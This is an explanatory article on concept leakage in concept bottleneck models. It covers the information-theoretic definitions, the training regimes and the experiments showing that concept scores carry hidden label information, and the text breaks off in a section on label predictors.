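# Concept leakage: why concept representations aligned with human concepts may still carry other information

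## What is concept leakage?

Concept leakage occurs when a machine learning model's representation of a human-named property, or concept, also carries information that isn't part of that concept. It occurs in concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that first predict a set of concepts from an input such as a photograph, and then predict a label from those concepts. This design is meant to let a person see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any wrong concepts. Leakage threatens both uses, because a score named "fur" may also encode whether the animal is a cat.

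### The model and a running example

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the architecture its name and usual form. Each training input x has a label y and k annotated concepts c. A concept encoder g maps the input to concept representations, and a label predictor f maps those representations to the label, so the prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)). The k concepts are called a bottleneck because f receives information about the input only through them. In one of the paper's two tasks, the model grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. In the other, it identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

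*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a much smaller example. A model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Suppose every animal in the collection has both. The correct concept values then don't help distinguish cats from dogs, yet the model can still classify the photographs accurately. The encoder gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs, and the label predictor compares the two probabilities.

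In an invented example, the encoder outputs 0.92 for fur and 0.88 for tail on every cat, and 0.88 for fur and 0.92 for tail on every dog. The label predictor computes the probability of "cat" as σ(100 × (fur − tail)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It therefore gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 for cats and 0.02 for dogs. Both concept predictions are correct on every photograph, since all four scores are above 0.5.

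This leakage depends on whether the encoder passes hard or soft concepts to the label predictor. A hard concept is a 0 or a 1, and in this example both animals would yield (1, 1), so the label predictor couldn't tell them apart. A soft concept is a real-valued score, usually the probability itself, though many models use the logit instead, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.92 corresponds to a logit of 2.44 and 0.88 to 1.99, so logits also preserve the difference between cats and dogs.

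A concept embedding is a whole vector for a single concept, and it has far more room. In the best-known design, from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, the network computes two vectors for each concept from the input, ĉᵢ⁺ for "present" and ĉᵢ⁻ for "absent". A scoring function turns the pair into a probability p̂ᵢ, and the label predictor receives the mixture

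ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

Training pushes p̂ᵢ to match the annotation, but the vectors may still differ from one furry animal to the next. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted this extra capacity because they designed the model for tasks whose annotated concepts are not enough to predict the label.

### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes. L_C is the loss that penalises wrong concept predictions, summed over training examples and concepts. L_Y is the loss that penalises wrong labels, summed over training examples.

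- **Independent:** g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y). The label predictor learns from the true concepts, although at test time it receives the encoder's output.
- **Sequential:** g is the same as before. Then f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so it learns from the encoder's actual scores.
- **Joint:** f and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)], where the positive number λ sets how much concept errors count.

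In the cat-and-dog case, independent training gives the label predictor only the input (1, 1), with cats and dogs equally often. It therefore outputs 0.5, which doesn't distinguish cats from dogs but also uses no leaked information. Sequential training lets f use any difference between cats and dogs in the scores. For instance, if tails were harder to make out in photographs of cats, the tail score would be lower for cats. In joint training, the label loss also reaches the encoder and pushes it to create such a difference.

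Doing so barely raises the concept loss. An encoder that outputs 0.90 for both concepts on every photograph has a concept loss of 0.2107 per photograph (the standard cross-entropy, in natural logarithms), and the best label predictor on top of it has a loss of 0.693, the same as chance. Changing the outputs to 0.92 and 0.88 raises the concept loss to 0.2112 and cuts the label loss to 0.018. The joint objective is lower for this leaky encoder than for the first one even at λ = 1,000. These numbers illustrate the argument of Havasi and colleagues that slightly distorting the concepts raises the concept loss only a little but greatly reduces the label loss.

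According to *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026), joint training gives the best label accuracy, independent training gives the best concept accuracy but somewhat lower label accuracy, and sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. The original results from Koh and colleagues only partly match this summary. On the birds, joint training gave the lowest label error among bottleneck models, at 19.9% against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training (an ordinary network without concept supervision reached 17.5%). But joint training also gave the lowest concept error, at 3.1% against 3.4% for the other two, so a good concept score doesn't show that the label had no influence on what the encoder learned. On the x-rays, sequential and joint training tied on label error.

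### What an intervention does

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept with a chosen value at test time, and the label predictor recomputes its answer. This changes only the model's internal value, not the animal or the knee. When the concepts work as intended, interventions make predictions much more accurate. On the x-ray task, where the label is a grade from 0 to 3, Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten concepts with their true values, and the typical error (root mean square) fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

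The same operation does damage in the leaky cat-and-dog model. The person sees a fur score of 0.88, knows that the animal has fur, and sets the score to 1.

| Concept values passed to the label predictor | Probability of "cat" for a cat | Probability of "cat" for a dog |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Fur set to 1 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Fur and tail both set to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

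Although the intervention was correct, it made the model classify every dog as a cat. Setting both concepts to their true values removes the hidden signal, and the model is back to guessing at chance. Koh and colleagues observed a milder version of this on the x-rays. When they trained a joint model with λ = 0.01, so that the label dominated training, replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

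The form of the representation also affects interventions. In a model that passes on logits, there is no obvious way to set a concept to 1, since a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. On the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and to the 5th for "absent". They suspected that this workaround was part of the reason why interventions worked less well on the sequential and joint models. In a concept embedding model, the person sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects ĉᵢ⁺ or ĉᵢ⁻. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also made such replacements at random during training, so that the label predictor would learn to respond to them. But the network computes the selected vector from the photograph, so anything else the vector encodes about the animal remains after the intervention, whereas replacing a scalar score with 1 removes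 any other information it carried.

### Entropy, mutual information and processing

To say how much a representation carries, most definitions of leakage use information theory. Three notions are enough.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). With equal numbers of cats and dogs, H(Y) is 1 bit. With nine cats to every dog, it falls to 0.47 bits, because guessing "cat" is right 90% of the time.

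Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another: I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), where H(A) is the entropy of A and H(A | B) is the average entropy that remains once B is known. If 90% of cats and 10% of dogs have pointed ears, and the classes are equally common, then knowing whether an animal has pointed ears reduces the uncertainty about its species from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(A; B | Z), is the same reduction when Z is already known.

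By the data-processing inequality, processing B cannot add information about A. If a variable Z depends only on B and random noise, then I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; B). For example, introducing random errors into 10% of the ear annotations reduces their information about the species from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

Two consequences follow for concept models. First, the encoder works from the photograph alone, so its output cannot contain more information about the label than the photograph does, and any information that leaks was already in the photograph. Second, if a fur score depended only on whether fur was present, it could not carry more information about the species than the true presence of fur does. When it does carry more, the encoder must have used something else in the image.

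### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Early descriptions of leakage were informal. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) described representations that "encode information beyond the pre-defined concepts". Later work distinguishes two cases by what the extra information is about. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses both in terms of mutual information. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ its learned representation and Y the label.

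Task leakage occurs when the representation carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

In the running example, the true concept "fur" carries 0 bits of information about the species, since every animal has fur. The fur score is 0.92 for all cats and 0.88 for all dogs, so the score alone carries 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species and is an excess of 1 bit over the true concept.

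Inter-concept leakage is the corresponding excess about a different concept j:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

The subtraction is needed because concepts are correlated in the world, and a faithful representation inherits those correlations. Suppose that in a wider collection of animals, half have fur, half have a tail, and the two annotations agree in 80% of cases. The true presence of fur then carries 0.28 bits about the tail. An encoder that reproduced the fur annotation perfectly would carry the same 0.28 bits, and without the subtraction this would count as leakage even though the encoder made no error. If the fur score revealed the tail with certainty, it would carry 1 bit, and the excess 0.72 bits would be leakage. Moreau and colleagues similarly describe inter-concept leakage as information about other concepts "beyond their natural correlations", though their formula compares two learned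 representations with each other rather than a representation with a true concept. The subtraction in task leakage has the same purpose, since a concept is supposed to help predict the label and only information beyond what the true concept carries is suspect.

These comparisons use totals, so an excess proves that outside information is present, but the lack of an excess does not rule it out. Suppose a score for "pointed ears" ignores ears and instead encodes coat colour, which carries 0.4 bits about the species. The true concept carries 0.53 bits, so there is no excess and, by the definition, no task leakage, even though none of the score's information comes from ears.

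### Complete concept sets

The fur-and-tail model leaked because its concepts could not distinguish cats from dogs. A concept set is complete when it contains everything in the input that is relevant to the label, or I(Y; X | C) = 0, where X is the input, Y the label and C the full set of true concepts. Havasi and colleagues turn this into a score, I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), which is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts capture. A complete set scores 1. Fur and tail score 0, because the photograph determines the species but the concepts give no information about it. Adding "retractable claws", which cats have and dogs lack, would raise the score to 1.

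Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, since annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. In his example, a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles.

The literature sometimes conflates incompleteness with leakage. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines task leakage as I(Y; X | C) > 0. If C stands for the annotated concepts, this condition is incompleteness. The formula contains no learned representation, so it has the same value for every model trained on the same data. By this definition, a cat-and-dog model with hard concepts, which does no better than chance, would leak exactly as much as one with soft concepts, which classifies almost perfectly. Comparing I(Ĉᵢ; Y) with I(Cᵢ; Y) does distinguish the two models, and from here on "task leakage" has that sense.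 Training on an incomplete concept set encourages leakage, but a given model may not leak.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

Papers on concept models regularly call a representation "aligned" with human concepts, and they do not all mean the same thing.

In the loose sense, a score is aligned when it predicts the annotation well. Koh and colleagues say that the validity of interventions depends on how well predicted concepts align with true ones, and they estimate that alignment by concept accuracy on held-out data. The Concept Alignment Score of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues extends the idea to vectors by grouping examples with similar representations and checking whether the members of each group share the same annotation. The leaky fur score passes both tests. It is always on the correct side of 0.5, and the group of 0.92s and the group of 0.88s each contain only animals with fur. *If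 Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) concludes that high concept accuracy does not guarantee a human-aligned meaning.

The strict sense of alignment comes from Marconato, Passerini and Teso's *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023). Roughly, a learned variable is aligned if it depends on only one human concept and moves in a consistent direction as that concept changes. They compare the test to turning knobs, one for each property of the world, and watching which learned variables respond. If we replace the cat with a dog but keep the fur the same, the fur score drops from 0.92 to 0.88. The score changed even though the fur didn't, so it was never aligned in this sense.

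The two senses of alignment lead to opposite explanations of the same example. Havasi and colleagues blame soft scores, which can carry information beyond the concept itself. Marconato and colleagues reply that the cause is a lack of alignment, and that a representation truly aligned to fur and tail could not separate cats from dogs, even if it were continuous. Much of the disagreement over whether aligned representations can leak comes from using "aligned" in these two senses. Loosely aligned representations clearly can leak, as the fur score does, so only the claim about strictly aligned ones needs proof.

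## How was leakage first shown?

The first experiments on leakage appeared in May 2021, about a year after the original concept bottleneck paper. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) compared how well a model's concept score and the true concept each predicted the label. A month earlier, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) had warned in *Is Disentanglement all you need?* that if a task depends on information missing from the annotated concepts, a model will either predict labels poorly or have "impurities" in its concept representations. Their experiments dealt with other questions, such as how many annotations a model needs.

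### Models with a single concept

Margeloiu and colleagues used the same two tasks as Koh and colleagues, knee x-rays and birds. On the x-rays, they reduced the bottleneck to one concept and trained a separate model for each of the ten concepts. One clinical finding only weakly predicts the overall arthritis grade, so a model that used only that finding should do badly. To measure how badly, they built a "concept oracle", which applies the label predictor from independent training to the concept's true value. If a one-concept model clearly beats the oracle, its concept score must carry information besides the concept.

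The errors below are root mean square errors on the x-ray grade, and the middle column averages the ten one-concept results.

| Training | Concept 10 alone | Average over the ten concepts, one at a time | All ten concepts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Joint training beat the oracle on every concept. Concept 10 was one of the two least informative concepts by the oracle's measure, yet it gave the best joint model, with an error almost as low as that of joint training with all ten concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that "there is no concept bottleneck" in such a model, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* later made the same claim about the whole architecture.

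Sequential and independent training gave results much closer to the oracle's, so Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and suggested that only independent training might work as intended. They treated the sequential results as similar to the oracle's, although the sequential error was lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts.

Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on λ, the weight on concept errors. They used λ = 1 for the x-rays, and a larger value would have kept the scores closer to the annotations. They also report label errors but no concept errors for the one-concept models. The table therefore shows that label information passed through the score meant to represent a concept, but not that the score still predicted that concept accurately.

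### What the saliency maps showed

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which show which inputs most influenced an output. They first mapped how much each concept influenced the predicted bird label, and compared these maps with the oracle's using R², which is 1 when one map predicts the other perfectly. R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model, so the joint model weighted the concepts quite differently from the oracle, which used their true values.

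Margeloiu and colleagues then used saliency maps to trace concept scores back to the photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg under all three saliency methods they tried. These maps are limited evidence of leakage, because the independent models produced the same kind of map even though their encoders were never trained with a label loss. They also suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottlenecks.

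The bird annotations are another possible explanation. In the usual version of the dataset, every photograph of a species has the same list of attributes, so an encoder can predict the wing pattern from any feature that identifies the species. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) repeated the finding with a different saliency method in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*. The point that the method marked as most relevant was on average about 100 pixels from the correct body part, in images 299 pixels wide. They suggested the shared annotations as a likely cause, and noted that male and female mallards look different but have identical attribute lists.

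A year later, the same group tested this explanation with synthetic images of three playing cards, treating each card as a concept (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*). When the cards appeared in varied combinations, the correct card usually received 70% to 80% of the positive relevance. When each class had a fixed set of cards, most of the relevance maps missed the correct card. The two, three and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so the encoder could not learn from the training data which card was which.

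If a saliency map doesn't highlight the wing, the reason may thus be that the annotations never required the encoder to use it. Saliency maps also don't measure the information a score carries, since a score computed only from wing pixels could still reveal the species.

### Sequential training and the missing digits

A month later, Mahinpei and colleagues used the word "leakage", which Margeloiu and colleagues had not, and showed that the problem also occurs without joint training. They tested three remedies, the simplest of which was sequential training.

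Mahinpei and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and every 5 from the training and test images, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so a label predictor given the true concepts would always receive (0, 0) and could do no better than 50% accuracy. They trained the encoder on the concepts, froze it, and trained a label predictor on the probabilities it output. This label predictor reached 69% accuracy.

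The encoder had never received a label, or a positive example of either concept. Its scores still varied from image to image, because a score reflects how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "yes" and "no". The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, the direction in which they vary most. That component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

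The true concepts never vary here, so they carry 0 bits about whether a digit is odd. With two equally common classes, 69% accuracy requires the scores to carry at least 0.11 bits, all of which counts as task leakage. The experiment shows that the scores contain extra information and that a label predictor can learn to use it. Because this label predictor had nothing else to learn from, the result doesn't show how much a deployed model would rely on such information.

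Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concepts that do help with the task. They made a synthetic dataset with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, in which about 60% of the examples had a positive label. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The encoder predicted the concepts with 87.0% accuracy, and a label predictor trained on its scores reached 95.9%, so the imperfect predictions were far more useful for predicting the label than the correct values. A predictor trained directly on the features reached 99.3%. When they passed the scores through a sigmoid function, label accuracy fell to 89.5%, so the amount of leakage depended on a routine design choice as well as on the concepts and the data.

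### Random concepts

The digits 4 and 5 are related to odd and even, so Mahinpei and colleagues checked whether this mattered by replacing them with meaningless concepts. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and annotated each image by which side it fell on. The images were 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s in equal numbers, so chance accuracy was again 50%. They trained the models sequentially and averaged the accuracies over ten runs.

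| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A model trained directly on the pixels reached 99% accuracy, so a hundred meaningless soft scores preserved most of the information needed for the task. Accurate label predictions are therefore poor evidence that the named concepts matter for the label.

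Hard concepts also did better than chance, and Mahinpei and colleagues argued from this that leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take. But if the 0s and 1s match the annotations, their information belongs to the true concepts and is not task leakage. The advantage of soft over hard concepts is better evidence of leakage. It grew from 3 percentage points with one concept to 14 with a hundred. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, reverse this comparison, reporting that hard concepts leak more.

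### Adding spare dimensions

Another remedy is to add nodes to the bottleneck that have no annotated concept, in the hope that they will absorb any other information needed to predict the label and keep it out of the named concepts. Without annotations, these nodes can learn only from the label loss, so joint training is necessary.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data generated from three independent numbers, x, y and z. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the label was whether at least two of them were. They left out the concept for z. The true concepts for x and y agree half the time, and when they do, they determine the label. Otherwise the label depends on z, so a model using only those two true concepts could be right at most 75% of the time.

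They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Predicting the label from the true concepts for x and y gave an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained model with only those two concepts reached 0.999. Its two scores predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, and each also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were independent by construction. The scores therefore leaked even though they were accurate, which the one-concept x-ray models had not shown.

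Adding a spare node barely reduced leakage. The scores for x and y still predicted the missing concept, z, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The spare node itself was erratic, with an average AUC for z of 0.4 and an equally large standard deviation. Leakage persisted because nothing in the loss favours storing z in the spare node rather than in the named ones.

Inter-concept leakage occurred even when the concept set was complete. When Mahinpei and colleagues annotated all three concepts, the model had no missing information to make up for, but each score still predicted the other two with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

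### Concept whitening

The last remedy was to remove the correlations between concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed concept whitening in 2020. It replaces a normalisation layer inside the network with one that makes the internal dimensions uncorrelated and rotates them so that examples of a given concept score highest on one chosen dimension.

Mahinpei and colleagues applied the method to the digits 1 to 6, with the task of recognising digits below 4. The relevant concepts were "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". They assigned a dimension to each of the first two and left the third out of training. Most runs separated only one of the two concepts well, so they examined a run that had separated both and passed all three of the method's own purity checks. They trained a small neural network to predict concepts from one dimension at a time, and it could predict any of the three concepts from any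 dimension with more than 95% accuracy.

They gave two reasons why the leakage survived:

- **Uncorrelated variables can still share information.** If a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then a and a² have zero correlation, yet a determines a² completely.
- **The purity checks reduce each dimension to one number.** In an image network, a dimension is a grid of activations, which can hold much more than its summary.

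The 95% figure compares with about 83% for always answering "no" to "is this a 1?", since each digit makes up about a sixth of the images. The test network also received the whole grid, while the model's final layer received a single pooled value per dimension. The test therefore shows that the information was present in the dimensions, but not that this model could use it. Mahinpei and colleagues did find that the final layer gave "is a 1" a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" a weight of 0.056, although the two matter equally for the task, so reading those weights as an explanation would be misleading.

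### Empty concepts

A year later, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues at J.P. Morgan reproduced the missing-digits result in a simpler setting. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), they used points on a plane, drawn from four clusters. The concept was easy to learn but unrelated to the label in one version, and false for every point in another. They also replaced the neural label predictor with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each point the majority label of the three training points with the most similar scores. This rule needs no training, so a poorly trained label predictor could not distort the result.

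| Data | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, concept unrelated to the label | 49.5% | 85.6% |
| Clusters, empty concepts | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| Digits, with both concept digits removed | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| Digits, none removed | 59.6% | 64.2% |

The empty concepts gave the highest accuracy. The encoder only needed to place its boundary beyond all the points, and each score still reflected its point's distance from that boundary.

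The results for the full set of digits are closer to normal use. Recognising two of the ten digits should allow about 60% accuracy, because those two digits determine the answer for a fifth of the images and the rest are guesses. Hard concepts gave almost exactly this accuracy. Soft concepts added less than 5 percentage points, compared with 17 when the concept digits were missing. At least with this label predictor, soft scores add less when the concepts occur in the data than the extreme case suggests.

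Hard concepts removed the leakage, but they also removed the encoder's uncertainty, which can help predict the label. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one label's points lay where the two concept values overlapped, so being uncertain about the concept was evidence for that label. Hard concepts gave 51.9% accuracy on this dataset. To keep the uncertainty without the leakage, they ran the encoder many times with some neurons randomly switched off, converted each prediction to 0 or 1, and averaged the results. This raised accuracy to 95.2% on the overlapping data while leaving it at 50.2% on the missing-digits task. Averaging the soft predictions did not remove the leakage, as accuracy on the missing digits stayed at 64.9%.

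### Do separately trained models hide the same information?

These experiments examined each model separately. A later informal study, which its author posted as work in progress, tested whether two models encode the extra information in the same way. It used the bird photographs but kept each photograph's own annotations instead of giving every bird of a species the same list, which made the task harder. Sequential models identified about 40% of the birds and joint models about 70%, a large gap that hidden information could explain.

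The author trained two joint models from the same pretrained image network, with different random starting values in the layers above it. He then passed one model's concept scores to the other's label predictor. If each model had encoded the extra information in its own way, the mismatched label predictor should have lost the extra accuracy. Instead, the mixed pair improved at nearly the same rate as the original models. The two encoders had learned to encode similar information in similar places, and tended to put more of it in low-entropy concepts, such as attributes that few birds have.

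The models still largely shared a code when the author randomly switched off neurons while training one of them, but mixed pairs did badly when the two models had very different values of λ. Models trained without the pretrained network did not share a code, which suggests that the similarity came from starting with the same pretrained network. However, those models were much less accurate, so the comparison is weak. Even similar models did not have identical codes, since a small classifier could identify, 82% to 98% of the time, which of two models had produced a set of scores.

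The same study came closest to testing how much a model relies on the extra information. Replacing every score with a value based on the human annotations cut the joint models' accuracy from about 70% to about 15%, so their label predictors clearly depended on something in the scores that the annotations lacked. But the sequential models' accuracy also fell, from about 40% to 30%, although their encoders had never learned from the label. Some of the damage probably came from noisy annotations or from giving the label predictors values unlike those they were trained on, so the 55-point drop can't be used to measure reliance on leaked information.

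## How can an accurate concept score carry other information?

A concept score counts as accurate if it falls on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. That leaves a lot of room for other information. Suppose two concepts, C1 and C2, are independent and each is present half the time. An encoder gives C1 these scores:

| C1 | C2 | Score for C1 | Score thresholded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
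| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Anyone who knows the table can read both concepts from the score, because each combination of C1 and C2 has its own score. The score carries 1 bit about C2, and the true value of C1 carries 0 bits about C2, so the entire bit is inter-concept leakage. Thresholding still gives the correct value of C1 every time, and the score looks like a clean measurement of C1 because its correlation is 0.9999 with C1 and 0.01 with C2.

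Correlation misses the leak because it depends on how much each concept changes the score. Here the score equals 0.01 + 0.97 × C1 + 0.01 × C2, so C1 changes it 97 times as much as C2 does. Mutual information can detect the leak because it depends only on whether the score's values can be told apart.

### The effect of noise

A reader can recover the full bit only from the exact score. Suppose instead that the reader sees the score plus normally distributed noise.

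| Standard deviation of the noise | Information about C1 | Information about C2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.005 | 1 bit | 0.49 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
| 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |

The two possible scores for a given value of C1 differ by only 0.01, so a little noise makes them hard to tell apart. The scores for "present" and "absent" differ by almost 1, so they remain easy to distinguish under the same noise. Rounding the score to one decimal place would also remove the information about C2 and keep the information about C1.

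Neural networks don't normally add such noise. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so a gap of 0.01 easily reaches the label predictor. The gap is harder to use, because a linear predictor that turns it into a change of 4 in the log-odds of a label has to multiply the score by 400 and then cancel the much larger change that C1 causes. Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, discourage this solution. The number of bits in a score is therefore an upper limit on what a label predictor could use, and the predictor may use much less.

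### Rewarded leakage and honest uncertainty

If C2 helps predict the label, joint training can create a pattern like the one in the table because the pattern lowers the label loss by far more than it raises the concept loss, as in the fur-and-tail example.

Leakage can also occur without being rewarded in training. A calibrated probability depends on how clearly the concept is visible, so it varies with whatever affects visibility. Suppose half of all cats and half of all dogs have a tail, so having a tail carries no information about the species. Cats face the camera in 80% of their photographs and dogs in 20%. In side views, the encoder is always right about the tail and outputs 1 or 0. In front views, it is right 95% of the time and outputs 0.95 or 0.05.

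This encoder is 97.5% accurate, and each of its probabilities is exactly right. Its scores still carry 0.28 bits about the species, because a score of 0.95 or 0.05 means that the animal was facing the camera and was probably a cat. A label predictor that learned from these scores could name the species 80% of the time. Nobody trained the encoder on species, and better calibration wouldn't remove this information.

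In the missing-digits experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct probability of either concept was 0 for every image, so information could leak only through the network's deviations from 0. A perfectly calibrated encoder would have removed the leak in that experiment but not in the tail example.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the general problem with two terms from statistics. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information about the concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Concept training rewards only sufficiency. Minimality requires I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0, which means once the concept Cⱼ is known, its representation Zⱼ reveals nothing more about the input X. In the four-value table, the score still reveals C2 after C1 is known, so I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) is 1 bit for C1.

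An encoder cannot meet this condition exactly if some inputs leave the concept uncertain. For example, a blurred photograph may be compatible with both "tail" and "no tail". Minimality requires its scores to have the same distribution as the scores of all photographs with a tail, and as those of all photographs without one. The two distributions must then be identical, so the scores carry no information about tails. For uncertain concepts, training can only balance keeping information about the concept against reducing leakage.

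### Missing concepts

Leakage can improve label accuracy more when the concept set is incomplete, because the concepts then omit information needed to predict the label. Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a model with two of three concepts, and its label accuracy exceeded 90% for every value of λ they tried up to 0.1. Predicting the label from the true values of those two concepts alone would give at most 75% accuracy.

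Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of concepts used to train soft models on the bird photographs. Models that limit task leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost more label accuracy than the others when concepts were missing. This fits the idea that leakage compensated for the missing concepts in the other models, but the experiment compared label accuracies and did not measure the information in the scores.

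Havasi and colleagues also trained models on subsets of the available concepts. They gave a hard model a side channel, a path that lets information about the input bypass the named concepts. With it, the hard model matched the label accuracy of a jointly trained soft model without a side channel. They concluded that the side channel carries exactly the information that the soft model leaks. Equal accuracy only weakly supports this conclusion, since two models can be right equally often for different reasons.

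A simulation by Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, suggests that leakage may depend on the number of concepts. They generated artificial inputs in which some features determined the true concepts, then controlled the amount of leakage by adding other features directly to the concept scores and the label. Their leakage estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, and they suggested that a smaller bottleneck creates more potential for leakage. However, they constructed the scores by formula and trained no encoder, so the difference can't show how an encoder responds to a small concept set. It may partly reflect how hard the leakage was to estimate, a difficulty they also mention.

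### Weak concept supervision

Scores can also leak when no concept is missing. Havasi and colleagues compared training methods on two datasets whose concept sets were complete by the researchers' own measure. One was the usual set of bird photographs, and the other came from hospital records, where the label was an early warning score from 0 to 15 and the 22 concepts included "severe fever" and "mild hypotension". They counted a prediction as correct only when every concept for that example was right, which is much stricter than the usual average accuracy across concepts.

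| Training of the soft model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: label right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |

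Label accuracy can be good while concept accuracy is poor even if the scores don't leak, although Havasi and colleagues argue that this is only possible with leakage. At λ = 0.01, the bird model almost never got all 112 concepts right but still identified the species correctly 82% of the time. The independent model also identified the species far more often than it got every concept right, and its label predictor was trained on true concepts, so it could not have learned a hidden code. With 112 concepts, a few errors often leave the species recognisable.

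Two other rows of the table are better evidence. The independent model and the joint model with λ = 0.1 got all the concepts right about equally often, but the joint model's species accuracy was 10 percentage points higher. Some of this gain could come from the label predictor adapting to the encoder's usual mistakes. Sequential training allows the same adaptation but gained only 1 point. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the label loss change the encoder.

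Weak supervision doesn't always help. In the hospital records, reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 lowered concept accuracy by 6.6 points and left label accuracy almost unchanged.

### Label predictors and encoders that are too simple

A complete concept set helps only if the label predictor can compute the label from it. Suppose an animal belongs to class A when it has exactly one of two independent features, horns or stripes. The two concepts determine the class. But a linear label predictor, which adds up weighted scores and applies σ, cannot represent the "exactly one" rule. Its best prediction from the true concepts is 0.5 for every animal.

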